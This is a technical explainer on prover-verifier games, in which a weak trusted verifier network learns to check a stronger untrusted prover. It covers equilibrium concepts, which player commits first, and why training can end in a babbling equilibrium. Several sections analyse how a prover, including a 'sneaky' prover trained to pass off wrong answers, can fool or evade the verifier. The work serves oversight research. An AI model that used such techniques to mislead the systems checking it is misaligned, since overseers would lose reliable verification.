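# Which equilibria prover and verifier networks reach when they are trained together

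## The game, the two players and what counts as an equilibrium

A prover-verifier game is a method for training two neural networks together. The prover, a stronger but untrusted network, sends messages meant to persuade the verifier to accept a claim. The verifier, which is weaker but trusted, reads the messages and is rewarded in training for judging the claim correctly. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* because users often have no good way to check the answers that machine-learning systems produce. The hope is that the two networks will settle on a procedure that lets the verifier check the prover.

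A prover-verifier game can have several equilibria, or stable outcomes. In some, the verifier checks the prover's claims properly, but in at least one other it ignores the prover entirely. Networks trained together may therefore settle on an equilibrium in which the verifier doesn't check the claims properly.

### A verifier that sees part of an image

In one task that Anil and colleagues used, each image is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares containing exactly one plus sign, three squares across, in either colour. The verifier has to judge the claim that the plus is blue. It sees only a few small windows of the grid, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, can shift their positions. The prover sees the whole grid and is trained to make the verifier accept the claim, whether or not it is true.

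At the start of training, the numbers the prover sends have no particular meaning, but by the end both networks use them as a position in the image. If the image contains a blue plus, the prover sends its position, and the verifier looks there, finds the plus and accepts. If the plus is red, the prover sends the position of whichever patch looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects. The verifier can therefore judge images it could not search alone, even though the prover is trained to make it answer "blue" every time.

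This works because finding the plus is harder than recognising it. The same is true of many problems with large search spaces, where a network too small to find a solution may still be able to confirm one.

### Completeness and soundness

The standard for a good checking procedure comes from computational complexity theory. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, set out to widen the notion of a proof. They contrasted proofs that someone can write down in a book with proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt with questions. In their model the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has limited time and some coins to flip. A proof system must meet two conditions, which they numbered and which now go by these names:

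- **Completeness:** some prover can get every true claim accepted.
- **Soundness:** no prover can get a false claim accepted.

Both conditions tolerate a very small probability of error. In the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff give an example of how a weak verifier can protect itself without having to trust the prover. The example uses modular arithmetic, in which only remainders after division by some fixed number count. The prover claims that a number *a* is not a square in this arithmetic, which they knew no efficient way to decide without further information. The verifier picks *n* random numbers and squares them. For each square, it flips a coin in secret. On heads it sends the square as it is, and on tails it first multiplies the square by *a*. The prover must then report every coin flip. If the claim is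 true, the numbers sent on heads are squares and those sent on tails are not, so a powerful prover can tell them apart. If the claim is false, *a* is a square, so everything the verifier sends is a random square. The prover can then only guess, and it guesses all *n* coin flips correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ.

Completeness requires only one good prover, whereas soundness must hold against every possible prover. Even if the prover used in training never fools the verifier, a different one might.

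Neural networks inevitably make some errors, so the definition in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows for them. It requires that the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ when paired with a suitable prover, that it reject a false claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ against any prover, and that $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. The last condition rules out a verifier that ignores its input and accepts at random with probability $r$, because its errors are $\epsilon_c = 1-r$ and $\epsilon_s = r$, which add up to exactly 1.

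In the interactive proofs introduced in 1985, a mathematician designs the verifier's procedure, but in a prover-verifier game the verifier has to learn its procedure through training. What it learns therefore depends heavily on what training rewards.

### The two losses

Training lowers a number called the loss. Write $x$ for the input, $z$ for the prover's message, $y$ for the correct label and $y'$ for the label that the prover defends. Let $p_v(\cdot \mid x,z)$ be the probability that the verifier gives to a label after seeing the input and the message. Anil and colleagues set the losses of the verifier and the prover as

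$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y'\mid x,z)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples and messages. The verifier's loss is low when it gives high probability to the right answer. The prover's loss is low when the verifier gives high probability to the answer that the prover is defending. In a yes-or-no task the prover always defends "yes".

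Both formulas contain the same verifier probability and differ only in the label. If the verifier assigns "blue" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the losses on a single image, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Colour of the plus | Verifier's probability for "blue" | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (true claim) | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Blue (true claim) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
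| Red (false claim) | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Red (false claim) | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The two players have identical losses on true claims, so they share a goal there, but on false claims any change in the verifier's probability that helps one player hurts the other. The whole game is therefore neither cooperative nor zero-sum (in a zero-sum game, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other). Even the false claims taken alone are not quite zero-sum under these losses, because the sum of the two losses is not constant. It is 1.39 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.41 at 0.9.

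Hammond and Adam-Day use a variant that separates exactly into a shared part and an opposed part. Let $A$ be the verifier's worst error rate on true claims and $B$ its worst error rate on false ones. The verifier minimises $A+B$ and the prover minimises $A-B$, so they share the goal of lowering $A$ and have opposite goals for $B$. Their general definition of a prover-verifier game is looser. It requires a verifier that aims for the true label but cannot solve the problem alone, a prover that can solve it, and objectives for the two sides that do not fully coincide.

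Other designs use separate networks for the cooperative and adversarial roles. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a version for language models with a helpful prover, which produces correct answers that the verifier should accept, and a sneaky prover, which produces incorrect answers that may fool it. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), two provers select which parts of an encoded image the verifier sees, and the verifier can also decline to classify.

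### Best responses and equilibria

A player's strategy here is the full set of its network's weights, $w_p$ for the prover and $w_v$ for the verifier. The weights determine how the network behaves on every input, so choosing a strategy means choosing much more than a single message.

The basic notion is the **best response**, the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player:

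$$\mathrm{BR}_p(w_v)=\arg\min_{w_p}\mathcal{L}_p(w_p,w_v),\qquad \mathrm{BR}_v(w_p)=\arg\min_{w_v}\mathcal{L}_v(w_p,w_v).$$

If the verifier looks wherever the message points, the prover's best response is to send the position of the blue plus when there is one, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Each is a best response to the other:

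$$w_p^*\in\mathrm{BR}_p(w_v^*),\qquad w_v^*\in\mathrm{BR}_v(w_p^*).$$

A complete and sound checking procedure passes this test. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it has nothing to gain by changing, and the prover already gets every true claim accepted and cannot get a false one accepted. What game theorists call a babbling equilibrium also passes. In this case, the prover's messages carry no information about the image, and the verifier keeps its windows in the same place whatever the message. The prover can't change the verdict by sending a different message, and the verifier wouldn't judge any better if it used the messages.

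The Nash test moves one player's weights and holds the other's still. In a **Stackelberg equilibrium** one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, responds. The leader's strategy is the one that is best for it once the follower has best-responded. With the verifier leading,

$$w_v^*\in\arg\min_{w_v}\ \max_{w_p\in\mathrm{BR}_p(w_v)}\mathcal{L}_v(w_p,w_v),\qquad w_p^*\in\mathrm{BR}_p(w_v^*).$$

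The maximum matters only when the follower has several equally good responses, and it means the leader assumes the follower will choose the one that is worst for the leader. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) adopt this convention in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, while Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique. Ties do occur in this game. For example, every prover is a best response to a verifier that ignores messages. Swapping the players' roles gives the version in which the prover leads, and Anil and colleagues proved that whether the equilibrium is sound depends heavily on which player leads.

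All of these definitions compare a strategy with every alternative, which is far more than anyone can check for a network with many weights. A **local equilibrium** meets the condition only against small changes of strategy. For the Nash case, with $W_p$ and $W_v$ standing for small neighbourhoods of the two players' current weights,

$$\mathcal{L}_p(w_p^*,w_v^*)\le\mathcal{L}_p(w_p,w_v^*)\ \text{ for all } w_p\in W_p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_v(w_p^*,w_v^*)\le\mathcal{L}_v(w_p^*,w_v)\ \text{ for all } w_v\in W_v.$$

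Fiez and colleagues use derivatives to test for equilibria. The two players are at a local Nash equilibrium if each player's loss is flat and curves upwards in every direction with respect to its own weights. For a local Stackelberg equilibrium, they apply the same test to the leader's loss with the follower's reaction taken into account, and require the follower to be at its own best response.

How much local Nash and local Stackelberg equilibria differ depends on the kind of game. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) notes that the versions defined by derivatives coincide when both players have the same objective. Fiez and colleagues showed that in zero-sum games every stable Nash equilibrium is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium, though a local Stackelberg equilibrium may not be a stable Nash equilibrium. A prover-verifier game belongs to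 neither class, so neither result establishes how its local Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are related.

Last comes the learning rule. In **gradient play** each player follows the gradient of its own loss, the direction in which that loss changes fastest, and treats the other player as fixed:

$$w_p\leftarrow w_p-\eta_p\nabla_{w_p}\mathcal{L}_p(w_p,w_v),\qquad w_v\leftarrow w_v-\eta_v\nabla_{w_v}\mathcal{L}_v(w_p,w_v).$$

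The learning rates $\eta_p$ and $\eta_v$ set the step sizes. Anil and colleagues trained their networks in roughly this way, updating the two players in turn, because working out how the other player would react often takes too much computation. The updates stop where both gradients are zero, but such a point is not necessarily an equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium training reaches

When a game has several equilibria, working out which one to expect is the problem of **equilibrium selection**. The answer depends on the learning rule, where the players start and how fast each learns relative to the other.

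The simplest illustration is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which is worth a lot but takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained players from a grid of 441 starting points. Ordinary gradient learning led to the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of those points. The share rose to 42.6% when each player also took account of how its own choices would shape the other's learning. The game and its equilibria were the same in both cases, but the second learning rule enlarged the stag equilibrium's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which learning ends up there.

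The image task has the same coordination problem as the Stag Hunt, although the Stag Hunt is a two-choice game and much simpler than a pair of neural networks. Reading the messages helps the verifier only if the prover sends informative ones, and sending informative messages helps the prover only if the verifier reads them, so neither player can start the code alone.

The learning rule can matter even more than those percentages suggest. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (2016) presents games in which almost every starting point that leads to a given equilibrium under one standard rule fails to lead there under another. A single setting within a rule can also matter. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which sustained cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria. They varied how far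 each learner moves towards its newly learned best response at each update, which changed the sizes of the basins but not the equilibria themselves. Gradual updating enlarged the basin of whichever equilibrium the payoffs, discounting and exploration already favoured, whether or not that was cooperation.

Relative speed can decide which player leads. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, use the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their emails to it, and the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours while spammers change tactics once a week, spammers care about how their emails fare against the filter's next version, and the spammers lead. In general, the faster player has time to reach its best response between two moves of the slower one, so the slower player leads. This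 result requires the slower player to judge its moves by its loss after the other has reacted, which gradient play alone does not ensure.

People who train provers and verifiers make these choices even if they don't think of them as selecting an equilibrium. On a task simpler than the image search, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every prover update. On the image task, they started with equal numbers of updates, then gave the prover more, up to fifteen, once the verifier's accuracy held above 75%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains its language models in alternating rounds and restarts each from its base model every time, so the starting point stays the same while the opponent changes.

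Training may also reach no equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that there are games in which no learning process converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this proof relies on a game with unusual numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. Without those, a process that picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it would converge, but computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. After more than seventy years of attempts, nobody knows a rule whose steps are easy to compute and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none exists unless computing equilibria is easy. Convergence proofs for natural learning rules mostly cover special classes, such as zero-sum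 games, that do not include the prover-verifier game.

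## Which equilibria are sound, and how that depends on who commits first

Anil and colleagues examined every order in which the prover and verifier can commit to their strategies. They found only two orders in which every equilibrium is complete and sound, and in both the verifier commits before the prover.

### The eight orders of play

A strategy covers every possible input, so it also matters when the players learn which input they face. If they commit together, the input can appear before or after they do, which gives two orders. If one commits first, the input can appear before both commitments, between them, or after both, which gives three orders for each choice of who goes first, and eight orders in all.

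Anil and colleagues compared the orders of commitment in a simplified setting. Each input $x$ has a fixed label $f(x)$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the prover always argues for 1. The prover's strategy assigns a message to each input. The verifier has a set of deterministic rules, each of which accepts or rejects based on the input and the message, and its strategy is a probability mixture of those rules. Both players can also use constant strategies, such as always sending the same message or always accepting. The most important assumption is that one of the verifier's rules is already perfect, meaning complete and sound, so the remaining question is whether the players end up using it.

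| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then the input | No | Coordination problem |
| Input, then prover and verifier together | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, input | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, input, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Input, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, input | No | Flood-the-zone |
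| Prover, input, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Input, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the input. If the image has a red plus, the verifier can choose "always reject" and have no loss without learning to check anything. Ordinary training avoids this because the network has to use one set of weights for thousands of different images, so only the other four orders are relevant to trained networks.

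### If the prover commits first

Anil and colleagues used a one-bit example to show that the game fails when the prover commits first. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the claim is true when it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The prover has two policies: sending the input or always sending 2. The verifier can mix three rules: accepting only message 1, rejecting everything and accepting everything. If the prover sends the input and the verifier accepts only message 1, the protocol is complete and sound.

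If the prover commits to honesty, the verifier responds with the first rule and makes no mistakes. The prover then loses nothing on true claims, but on false ones the probability of acceptance is zero, and the logarithm turns that into an infinite loss. If the prover commits to sending 2, the verifier can do no better than accept half the time. The prover's average losses are

$$\text{honest: } -\tfrac12\log 0-\tfrac12\log 1=\infty,\qquad \text{always 2: } -\tfrac12\log\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log\tfrac12=\log 2\approx 0.69.$$

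A prover that commits first therefore hides everything, and the verifier guesses. The honest protocol isn't an equilibrium of this game. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of putting out so much disinformation that people can't work out what is true.

Giving the prover subtler options would not help. Suppose the verifier learns only from the messages, and a fraction $\pi$ of all claims are true. After message $m$, its best response is to accept with probability $r(m)$, the share of true claims among those that come with $m$. These shares average out to $\pi$ however the prover behaves. Since $-\log$ is a convex function,

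$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log r(m)\right]\ \ge\ -\log \mathbb{E}\left[r(m)\right]=-\log\pi,$$

and the two sides are equal only if no message tells the verifier anything. With half the claims true, messages that move the verifier to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 otherwise cost the prover 1.20, against 0.69 for saying nothing. The shape of the loss is responsible for this. If the prover's loss fell in a straight line as the probability of acceptance rose, its average would be the same whatever it revealed, and it would have no reason to hide anything (or to reveal it).

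So the conclusion that the prover should not commit first applies to this game and these losses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a different protocol in which the prover must commit first, because the method for constructing its opponent works only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

### If the verifier commits first

The argument for a leading verifier is simplest when the prover chooses its message after seeing the input. Write $a(x,m)$ for the probability that the verifier accepts input $x$ with message $m$. Whether the claim is true or false, the prover sends the message with the best chance of acceptance, so what counts is the maximum, $\bar a(x)=\max_m a(x,m)$. The verifier's loss is then

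$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}\left[-f(x)\log \bar a(x)-(1-f(x))\log\left(1-\bar a(x)\right)\right].$$

The verifier's loss is zero only if $\bar a(x)=1$ for every true claim (completeness) and $\bar a(x)=0$ for every false one (soundness). The perfect rule achieves zero loss, so a verifier that commits first will always choose a rule with zero loss, and every equilibrium is complete and sound. Conversely, every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, because the verifier's loss is already zero and the prover can't get anything more accepted.

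When the prover has to commit to a policy for all inputs at once, only its average loss matters. Against a verifier that never accepts a false claim, that average is infinite whatever the prover does. In the one-bit game, a prover facing the rule "accept only message 1" therefore has the same infinite average loss whether it is honest or always sends 2. If a verifier that commits first has to assume that ties will go against it, the perfect rule no longer looks safe.

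Making the verifier slightly lenient fixes this. If it accepts everything with probability 0.01 and otherwise applies the perfect rule, the prover's loss is 2.30 when it is honest and 4.61 when it hides, so honesty is strictly better for it. The verifier's loss is only 0.005, and it goes to zero as the leniency shrinks. Anil and colleagues smoothed the verifier's labels in their experiments, which similarly keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1.

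Their proof also assumes that if some prover could fool the verifier on a given input, the best-responding prover will. This holds if the prover can change its message on one input without changing its messages on others. With a more limited prover, a policy that fools the verifier on one input may do badly on others, so the prover may never use it.

### If neither commits first

When the players choose simultaneously, the relevant concept is the Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-leading equilibrium is complete and sound, and every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues therefore concluded that every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

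The reverse is false. In the one-bit game, suppose the prover always sends 2 and the verifier tosses a coin between accepting everything and rejecting everything. If only the prover switches to honesty, nothing changes, because the verifier ignores the messages. If only the verifier switches to accepting just message 1, it rejects every true claim with certainty, because every message is a 2, and its loss becomes infinite. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, although both could do better on true claims by changing together. This is the coordination problem in the table, and the pair of strategies is called a babbling equilibrium.

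A verifier that commits first escapes this trap because it evaluates a change by the outcome after the prover responds. Switching to the (slightly lenient) perfect rule makes honesty the prover's best response, and the verifier's loss drops from 0.69 to nearly zero. The switch therefore benefits the verifier under the Stackelberg test but not under the Nash test.

The corollary let Anil and colleagues search for a Nash equilibrium, which takes less computation, and then check whether it was also a verifier-leading one. To check, they froze the verifier and optimised against it, first by training the prover further and then by adjusting the messages for individual inputs. These two attacks match the two sound orders in the table.

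### Separate helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the verifier-leading game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. The verifier gives each written solution a score $v$ between 0 and 1. A single prover writes the solutions, in either the helpful or the sneaky role.

The prover's reward is a function $r(v,q)$, where $v$ is the verifier's score and $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. Every solution that fits must earn more than any that doesn't, and the reward for fitting solutions must increase with $v$. For example, the reward could be $1+v$ for a fitting solution and 0 for any other. The verifier is trained on an equal mix of solutions from the two roles, and its loss is zero only if it scores every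 correct solution it sees at 1 and every incorrect one at 0.

Completeness is a stronger requirement here because the helpful prover has to find a correct solution to every problem as well as convince the verifier of it. Soundness means that no prover from the same family of models can get a score above 0 for an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues limited soundness to one family because they wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training.

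They proved that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly the strategies with both properties. If both properties hold, the helpful prover earns the maximum $r(1,1)$, the sneaky prover can't earn more than $r(0,1)$, and the verifier's loss is zero. Conversely, suppose the verifier's loss is zero at an equilibrium. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could earn more by getting it right. And if the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution, so the original pair could not have been an equilibrium.

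This design also removes the tie from the original game. A sneaky prover that fails to fool the verifier still earns a finite reward, so failure in that role doesn't outweigh the incentive to be convincing in the other role.

The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that some verifier can reach zero loss. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* states this explicitly in its own variant of the proof, which begins from the existence of a perfect classifier. That is a strange assumption to make about a verifier that is supposed to be weak, but the proof needs only a verifier that fully accepts at least one correct solution to each problem and rejects all the incorrect ones. This weaker condition is another form of Anil and colleagues' perfect rule.

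The other assumption is that the prover's family contains every possible mapping from problems to solutions. The proof fails without it. Suppose there are two problems, the reward is $1+v$, and the sneaky prover's weights allow only two behaviours. It can write incorrect solutions that score 0 on both problems, for a total reward of 2. Or it can write an incorrect solution to the first problem that scores 0.9 while solving the second correctly, for a total of 1.9. The first behaviour earns more, so the prover adopts it. The verifier can then have zero loss at equilibrium even though a prover in the same family could fool it nine times out of ten on the first problem.

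Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models realise only some of these mappings and behave probabilistically, so their experiments don't match the theorem's conditions exactly. The sneaky player's options also matter in a simplified three-player game in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. A generator moves first by setting a threshold for accepting evidence, and two searchers respond. The final threshold depends heavily on how the sneaky searcher behaves.

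### When the verifier has no perfect rule

Every guarantee so far assumes that the verifier can carry out a perfect protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this restricts the guarantees to problems in NP, the class in which every true claim has a short proof that a fast procedure can check, because a proof system with no soundness error can't handle any others. Allowing some error extends interactive proofs to PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can decide with a moderate amount of memory.

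Suppose that in some group of inputs the verifier can't tell the true claims from the false ones, whatever the prover sends, and that 80% of the claims in the group are true. The prover sends whichever message the verifier accepts most readily, for true and false claims alike. If $q$ is the probability of acceptance for that message, the verifier's average loss in the group is

$$-0.8\log q-0.2\log(1-q).$$

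The slope of this expression is zero at $q=0.8$, where the loss is 0.50. Lowering $q$ to 0.01 to keep out the false claims would raise the verifier's loss to 3.69, nearly all of it from true claims. The leading verifier therefore commits to $q=0.8$ and accepts 80% of the false claims in the group. This is the equilibrium when the verifier leads, even though that order of play was supposed to be safe.

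The 0.8 correctly states the odds, but it is useless as a check because the verifier accepts the group's true and false claims at the same rate. The overall figures could still look good. If the group made up 5% of inputs and the verifier judged the rest perfectly, wrongly accepted claims would be 0.8% of the total. Treating every probability above one half as a "yes" would let in all the group's false claims.

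No checking procedure exists in that group, so the equilibrium doesn't keep the verifier from using one. Hammond and Adam-Day set out to show a worse case, where log loss can lead the verifier away from a procedure that does exist. They count a protocol as valid if its worst error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1. They proposed that, without a perfect rule, being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid. Their example has four inputs, of which 1 and 3 are true claims, and a prover with three strategies.

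| Prover's strategy | Sends on 0 (false) | Sends on 1 (true) | Sends on 2 (false) | Sends on 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. The verifier can mix three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8, and the prover plays parity. The verifier then accepts every true claim, and no prover strategy in the table gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the protocol is valid. It isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can raise its chance of acceptance on input 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by switching from parity to fold.

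Hammond and Adam-Day's example for the other half doesn't work. In it, the prover plays copy, which sends 3 on input 3, and only the accept-everything rule accepts that message. All three rules accept message 1, so the prover would switch to fold. The leading verifier in this game splits its probability equally between the first two rules, and the result is valid.

The claim itself is true, as another example shows. Suppose the verifier has two checks but only has time to run one on each claim, and the prover's messages don't affect either check.

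| Kind of claim | Share of inputs | Check 1 | Check 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 32% | Passes | Passes |
| False, fools check 1 | 8% | Passes | Fails |
| False, fools check 2 | 60% | Fails | Passes |

Choosing a check by tossing a fair coin is a valid procedure. The verifier accepts every true claim and half of each kind of false claim, so its worst errors add up to 0.5. Its average log loss is 0.47. It can reduce this to 0.20 by running check 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise rejecting without a check, and no other mixture does better. Check 2 doesn't help because it lets through a very common kind of false claim. Among the claims that pass check 1, 32 out of 40 are true, which again gives a group in which 80% are true. The verifier now accepts 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones that fool check 1. Its worst errors add up to 1, so the equilibrium isn't valid, even though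 a valid procedure was available.

The corollary about Nash equilibria also fails without a perfect rule. In the game with four inputs, the leading verifier mixes its first two rules equally. The prover is then indifferent between parity and fold, and either choice gives a verifier-leading equilibrium. If the prover plays parity, however, a verifier that took the prover as fixed could switch entirely to the first rule and make no mistakes, so this pair is not a Nash equilibrium, and a search confined to Nash equilibria would miss it. The leading verifier does not switch because the prover would then move to fold and get input 2 accepted every time.

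### Worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day restored the link between equilibria and valid protocols by replacing the average log loss with worst-case losses, under which the verifier minimises $A+B$, the sum of its worst error rates on true and false claims. The shares in the two-check example then no longer affect the result. The fair coin scores 0.5 and the mixture that did best under log loss scores 1, so the verifier chooses the coin. They proved that, whenever a valid proof system exists, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this new game.

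That theorem defines "approximate" loosely. Hammond and Adam-Day set the verifier's tolerance at the difference between 1 and the best loss it can guarantee, so an approximate equilibrium is in effect any outcome whose errors sum to less than 1. A verifier that accepted every true claim and 90% of the false ones would qualify. A gap of that size is enough for complexity theorists, because a verifier can repeat a randomised check with fresh coin flips until the difference is clear. A user who runs the check once gets much less assurance. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the group of look-alike claims, where the errors are $1-q$ and $q$ and add up to 1 whatever the verifier does.

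Worst-case losses are also harder to train on than averages, because the worst input may not be in the training data. Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which minimising the average error is nearly good enough. The worst error in the data must be close to the worst error over all inputs, and a verifier trained on the average must have a worst-case error on that data close to the lowest achievable. They suggest adding a third player when these conditions fail, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim on which the verifier does as badly as possible. The verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last, and the equilibria match those of the two-player game. The adversary must be able to produce any input with its correct label, which is easy for pictures of plus signs but much harder for claims that people can't yet check themselves.

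## Why training can settle on a verifier that ignores the prover

Gradient training changes a network only in ways that lower its loss. At a babbling equilibrium, the prover's messages carry no information and the verifier ignores them, so neither network can lower its loss by changing on its own.

### How a code forms or fails to form

Suppose half of all claims are true, the verifier sees only the prover's message, and the prover can send message A or message B with any claim. Let $s_1$ be the probability that it sends A with a true claim and $s_0$ the probability that it sends A with a false one. The verifier accepts with probability $r_A$ after A and $r_B$ after B. Under the log losses that Anil and colleagues used, the slopes are

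$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_p}{\partial s_1}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_p}{\partial s_0}=-\tfrac12\log\frac{r_A}{r_B},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_v}{\partial r_A}=-\tfrac12\left(\frac{s_1}{r_A}-\frac{s_0}{1-r_A}\right).$$

If the verifier treats the two messages alike, then $r_A=r_B$ and the prover's slopes are zero. If the prover sends A equally often with true and false claims, the verifier's slope for A is zero at $r_A=\tfrac12$, and the same holds for B. Training stops when both conditions hold and $r_A=r_B=\tfrac12$, because all the slopes are then zero.

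Networks start from random weights, so the slopes are rarely exactly zero, but they can be very small. If the verifier accepts A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time, the prover's slope is 0.02. At 90% and 10%, the slope is 1.10, about 55 times as steep.

Whether a small accidental difference grows depends on what the players are rewarded for. If the prover were rewarded whenever the verifier judged a claim correctly, its slope for false claims would have the opposite sign. Suppose message A then happened to accompany true claims slightly more often. The verifier would accept A a little more, and the prover would send A more with true claims and less with false ones. The difference would grow into a code that distinguishes true claims from false ones, so babbling would be an unstable equilibrium.

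The prover in this game wants every claim accepted, so it has the same incentive to send a given message whether the claim is true or false. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the prover starts by sending message A with 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The verifier learns to accept claims that come with A 60% of the time, and the prover responds by sending A more often with both kinds of claim. When it sends A with 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, only 57% of the claims that come with A are true. Once it sends A with every claim, that figure falls to 50%, and A no longer carries any information about whether a claim is true.

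### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Economists call messages cheap talk if the sender can send any of them, true or false, without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey some information when the sender's and receiver's interests differ only somewhat. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in. For example, suppose the truth is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The sender can then credibly say "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and the receiver answers with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. At the boundary, the sender would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both answers, so it has no reason to misreport on either side.

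Such a compromise is impossible with a prover, because if two messages had different chances of acceptance, it would send only the better one. All the messages it does send must therefore have the same chance. Since the verifier accepts each message as often as the claims behind it are true, each message must have the same share of true claims behind it, so the messages carry no information. Babbling is therefore the only possible outcome when the verifier has nothing to check. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes, showing that a fully revealing equilibrium exists when the players have common interests and that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives them the same payoffs as babbling.

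The alternative is hard evidence, which a sender can produce only when it is true. In the standard model, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes it, people can withhold information but can't lie. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, trace the model to work from around 1980, including papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. A salesperson knows how good a product is and can either prove it to a buyer or keep quiet. In every equilibrium with sensible beliefs, the salesperson reveals everything, a result known as unraveling.

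Suppose a product's quality is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the buyer pays what the product is worth on average, given what the seller shows.

| Sellers who keep quiet | What the buyer pays a quiet seller | Who would gain by showing proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Each time the better sellers disclose their quality, the average quality of those who stay quiet falls, which gives another seller a reason to disclose. With cheap talk this process never starts, because all five sellers can claim a quality of 4, and a buyer who hears "4" from everyone still pays 2.

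The image task mixes the two kinds of message. The prover can send any 32 numbers with any image, so the numbers alone are cheap talk. But no message can make the verifier's window show a blue plus in an image that doesn't contain one. A position together with what the verifier sees there is therefore hard evidence, but only after the two networks have learned a shared code that lets the verifier read the numbers as a position.

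### Learning a code when the players agree

Philosophers and biologists have studied how codes form in the simplest case, where sender and receiver want the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a model of this case in 1969. The sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal that has no meaning at the start. The receiver then picks an act, and both get a payoff if the act matches the state.

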